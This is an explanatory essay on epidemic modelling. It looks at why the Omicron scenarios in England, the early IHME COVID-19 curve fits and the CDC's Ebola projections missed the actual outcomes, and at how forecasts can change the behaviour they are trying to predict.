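The scenarios came from models at the University of Warwick and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). A list of assumptions in SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) gives "None" for voluntary behaviour in both models. The models estimated recent behaviour from the data but did not predict how people would respond to risk. LSHTM assumed that Omicron was intrinsically as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing. Warwick also tried lower severities, and its figures in the table assumed that Omicron was 20% to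 50% as severe as Delta.

People's behaviour probably did change. Keeling and Dyson (2024), who belong to the Warwick group, looked back at how well modellers could have forecast the wave's peak. They tracked the share of positive tests that were probably Omicron. Its growth depends on the difference between the two variants' growth rates. If both have the same recovery rate, that difference is

r_Omicron − r_Delta = (β_Omicron − β_Delta) × S/N

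If everyone halves their contacts, both variants' transmission rates halve, and so does the difference between them. That difference dropped from about 0.4 to 0.2 a day around 13 December in all seven health service regions of England. A change in the number of people seeking tests would not produce this drop if it affected both variants equally. Plan B was already in force, so official measures and voluntary caution may both have contributed.

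A drop of this size can more than halve an epidemic's peak. In a simple SIR model with half the population susceptible and a seven-day infectious period, 4.4% of people catch the infection each day at the peak if the growth rate is 0.4, and 1.9% if it is 0.2.

Omicron was also milder. In Keeling and Dyson's later fits, the risk of hospital admission was about half that for Delta. This was hard to establish in December, when an analysis of South African data put the risk at 20% of Delta's and one of British data put it at 65–89%. On 22 December, SPI-M-O judged in its *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021) that a precise estimate was extremely difficult because of differences in age, vaccination and earlier infection.

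Lower severity would reduce admissions and deaths but not infections. According to *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England*, 6.89% of people were infected at the peak in January. If infections were detectable for ten days on average, that prevalence implies roughly 390,000 new infections a day, compared with 600,000 to 2 million in the Plan B scenario. This rough estimate also suggests that transmission was lower than the models assumed.

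Keeling and Dyson then refitted their model every five days, as if complete data had been available throughout. Using data up to mid-December and assuming Delta's characteristics, the model projected a peak of more than 20,000 admissions a day. When they also estimated Omicron's severity and other characteristics, most projections included the true peak only from 11 January, when admissions had almost stopped rising. Refitting corrected the model, but too late for ministers, who had to decide before Christmas.

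### Scenarios, forecasts and the case for simpler methods

Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, blame SAGE's error on its reliance on mechanistic models and argue that it should also have used descriptive models, which extend observed trends. One of them had done this in December 2021 by scaling up the peak in deaths in Gauteng, the South African province where Omicron had already peaked. His worst case was equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England, which was too high but much closer to the actual 202 than the official range was.

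They also criticise the official ranges, whose upper ends were 6,000 deaths and 10,000 admissions, for implying that up to 60% of hospital patients would die. In England, the share who died had fallen from 43% in the first wave to 16% in the Delta wave. The calculation is unfair because SPI-M-O assembled its ranges from different scenarios, so the two upper ends may not come from the same one. But the two lower ends give 20%, still twice the 10% that occurred.

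The UK modellers reply that these were scenarios. SPI-M-O's table carried the warning "These are not forecasts or predictions", and the group added on 19 December that it could not assign probabilities to the different outcomes. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 2 December 2021* (2021) carried a similar warning and cautioned that the projections could not reflect changes in transmission too recent to appear in the data. A defence of the modelling groups in The Spectator Australia points out that some scenarios did include a milder Omicron and that nobody could tell which was likelier.

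Streicher and colleagues answer that a scenario becomes a forecast once the government chooses the policy it describes. This is only partly right, because the Plan B scenario also depended on assumptions about severity and behaviour, which the government did not choose. Still, a minister comparing policies needs to know what is likely to happen under each one. If no scenario for the existing policy includes a cautious public, the lowest figure looks like the minimum even though the actual outcome could be lower.

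SPI-M-O warned in its 15 December statement that fast-rising cases might lead people to mix less, and that festive gatherings might lead them to mix more. In the same document, it forecast 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year, which it called "highly likely", its term for a probability of 80% to 90%.

A wider range would not necessarily have helped. Before restrictions ended in July 2021, SAGE's scenarios for peak admissions ran from 100 to 10,000 a day. The actual peak, about 1,000, fell within that range, but the range was too wide to be much use for hospital planning. Cases began to fall that month instead of rising, and SPI-M-O later suggested that this may have been because people changed their behaviour and many were told to isolate.

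### South Africa's mixed methods

Streicher and colleagues contrast SAGE with the South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium, which they say got better results during Omicron because it combined mechanistic and descriptive models. *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning and budgeting* (Meyer-Rath, Hounsell and colleagues, 2023) gives the consortium's own history.

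The consortium's first compartmental model, in May 2020, projected about 50 million infections by October, or 82–88% of the population. By September, the consortium estimated the actual figure at 15.2 million, about a quarter of the population. Meyer-Rath and colleagues say the model underestimated the effect of restrictions and how closely people would follow them. In a later version they added behavioural feedback, including one scenario in which people became more careful once deaths passed 110 a day.

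The early projection of about 40,000 deaths nevertheless came close to the updated estimate of 37,000. The consortium had misinterpreted foreign fatality data and set the death rate too low. This offset its overestimate of infections, so comparing deaths alone would not have revealed either error.

Before the second wave, the government urgently wanted projections, but the consortium declined to provide them because it did not know what was driving the new rise in cases. It built warning indicators instead. From the third wave on, it published two-week statistical forecasts alongside longer scenarios from its compartmental model.

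The descriptive methods were not clearly successful during the Omicron wave. The consortium withheld its short-term forecasts of admissions at the start of the wave because nobody yet knew how many Omicron cases would need hospital care. The compartmental model correctly projected fewer admissions than in the third wave, mainly because so many South Africans had immunity from earlier infection. The consortium also analysed reinfections to estimate Omicron's properties within days. Its record is good evidence for using several methods and sometimes declining to forecast, but it doesn't show that mechanistic models caused SAGE's error.

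### The first IHME model

The Gauteng calculation used data from a place where the wave had already peaked. In March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington used data from Wuhan in a similar way, with much worse results. The White House cited the IHME's projections that month when it recommended extending stay-at-home orders.

The first IHME model had no susceptible or infectious people in it. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, explain that it fitted a curve to total deaths:

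D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − t₀))]

Here p is the final number of deaths, t₀ is the date of the peak, α sets how fast deaths rise, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve. Daily deaths then follow a symmetric bell curve, so half of all deaths occur by the peak.

The bell curve also assumes that the growth rate of daily deaths falls by the same amount every day, before and after the peak. If deaths double every three days two weeks before the peak, they halve every three days two weeks after it and every day and a half four weeks after it. In an epidemic where people relax as deaths fall, the decline slows down instead.

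The IHME team accounted for behaviour by adjusting the curve for the timing of distancing measures, using Wuhan to estimate the effect. Their director, Christopher Murray, criticised mechanistic modellers for assuming that people would carry on as normal, and said of his own model that "what we're capturing is the human behavioural response to the world around us". But the model assumed that the response in American states would resemble Wuhan's and would last.

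On 27 March, the model projected 10,243 deaths in New York, with an upper limit of 26,444. By 22 June, 31,125 people had died there. The 95% ranges in early versions were also far too narrow, since the next day's deaths fell outside them 70% of the time. Findl and Suárez report that critics blamed the symmetric curve and the lack of transmission equations. The symmetry is a good explanation for the errors in places such as Spain, where deaths stayed near their peak for longer than the model allowed. Errors may also have come from the height and timing of the peak, which the model had to project from early deaths and the experience of Wuhan.

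On 17 April, IHME replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13, with peaks two days apart, so the total could decline slowly. The new version followed deaths much better in late April and early May. IHME then combined its death curves with an SEIR model, and later replaced the fixed curve with a flexible one. Sudhakar and colleagues cite a comparison in which the flexible version was the most accurate of seven models. The institute's mechanistic model also did well at long horizons on the US hub.

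The first IHME model was data-driven and had no β, but it was biased because its curve had a fixed functional form. Its developers could not produce a slow decline by refitting the parameters p, α and t₀ until they changed the curve itself. The model erred in the opposite direction from those in Austin and England because it assumed too much caution rather than too little.

### The Ebola projections of 2014

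In September 2014, the CDC projected that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones. By the end of the epidemic, the official count for these two countries and Guinea combined was about 28,600.

The large figures came from assuming that the share of patients receiving care in settings that limited transmission would stay constant and that behaviour would not change, for example through safer burials. The CDC also modelled a scenario with about 70% of patients in such settings, in which the epidemic almost ended by January. Treatment centres opened, burial practices changed and cases declined, so the outcome was much closer to this scenario.

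The assumption of unchanged behaviour therefore explains much of the gap, but the CDC had stated it openly. The figure of 550,000 was wrong by a factor of about 20 as a forecast, but it remains untested as a scenario because its condition did not hold. In England, the policy condition did hold, so the criticism of SPI-M-O is stronger.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Epidemic forecasting is messier than weather forecasting* gives human behaviour as one reason diseases are harder to forecast than the weather. People who read a forecast may act differently, which can change the course of an epidemic but not of a storm.

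Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated how forecasts affect an epidemic, using an SIR model in which people reduced their contacts. When people reacted to current infections, the peak was about 8% lower than with no reaction. When they reacted to a forecast of the peak, it was about 12% lower because they started earlier. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further, while forecasts that were too low raised it. If people reacted slowly, the forecast made little difference. These results depend on the assumption that a worse forecast always makes people more careful, but people may stop believing a forecaster who keeps overpredicting.

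A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to the forecast. Suppose a hospital would have 1,000 patients at the peak if nobody reacted, and for every 100 patients in the published forecast, people become careful enough to prevent 60. A forecast of 1,000 would then lead to 400 patients and look badly wrong. A forecast of 625 would prevent 375, leaving 625 patients as predicted.

Adjusting a forecast for the reaction to it fails when that reaction is all or nothing. For example, a city with 200 intensive care beds might close its bars if the forecast exceeds that number. Say it will need 250 beds if the bars stay open and 150 if they close. If the forecast is 250, the city closes the bars and the forecast proves too high, but if it is 150, the bars stay open and it proves too low. No single number can be right, so the forecaster has to publish one figure for each policy.

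In Austin, forecasts in the winter of 2020–21 indicated that intensive care might run out of beds. Leaders publicised the forecasts, and the number of intensive care patients peaked at 190, against a capacity of about 200. The warning may have kept the number down, or the forecasts may have been too high.

A similar dispute concerns the first UK lockdown, on 23 March 2020. A week earlier, Imperial College London had published projections of very large numbers of deaths without strong measures. Streicher and colleagues later applied EpiNow2 to London's cases up to 20 March and estimated that Rt had already fallen below 1. They suggest that people may have changed their behaviour in anticipation, or that the projections were wrong. Publishing the projections is unlikely to have caused the fall, because most cases reported by 20 March came from infections before publication. Limited testing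 could also have flattened the case curve.

### What case histories cannot prove

Each of these epidemics happened only once, so nobody can observe what would have followed if officials had not seen the forecast. The cases are also unrepresentative, because a large, public error attracts more study than a routine forecast that was about right. In England, several things changed within a few weeks, including the variant, people's contacts and the share of infections that led to hospital admission.

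After a wave, modellers could narrow down the causes of a forecast's error by rerunning it with the behaviour that actually occurred and nothing else changed. If the new forecast matches the outcome, the assumed behaviour was probably the problem. If it is still wrong, the problem is in the equations, the other parameters or the starting data. Streicher and colleagues propose this kind of check and say that SAGE never carried it out.

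For Austin, the rerun would use the mobility data from the 20 days after each forecast date. It would still be incomplete, because phone data do not capture mask-wearing or open windows, and it could not show why people stayed at home. To learn whether the forecasts themselves had an effect, researchers would need to compare cities that published them with similar cities that did not.
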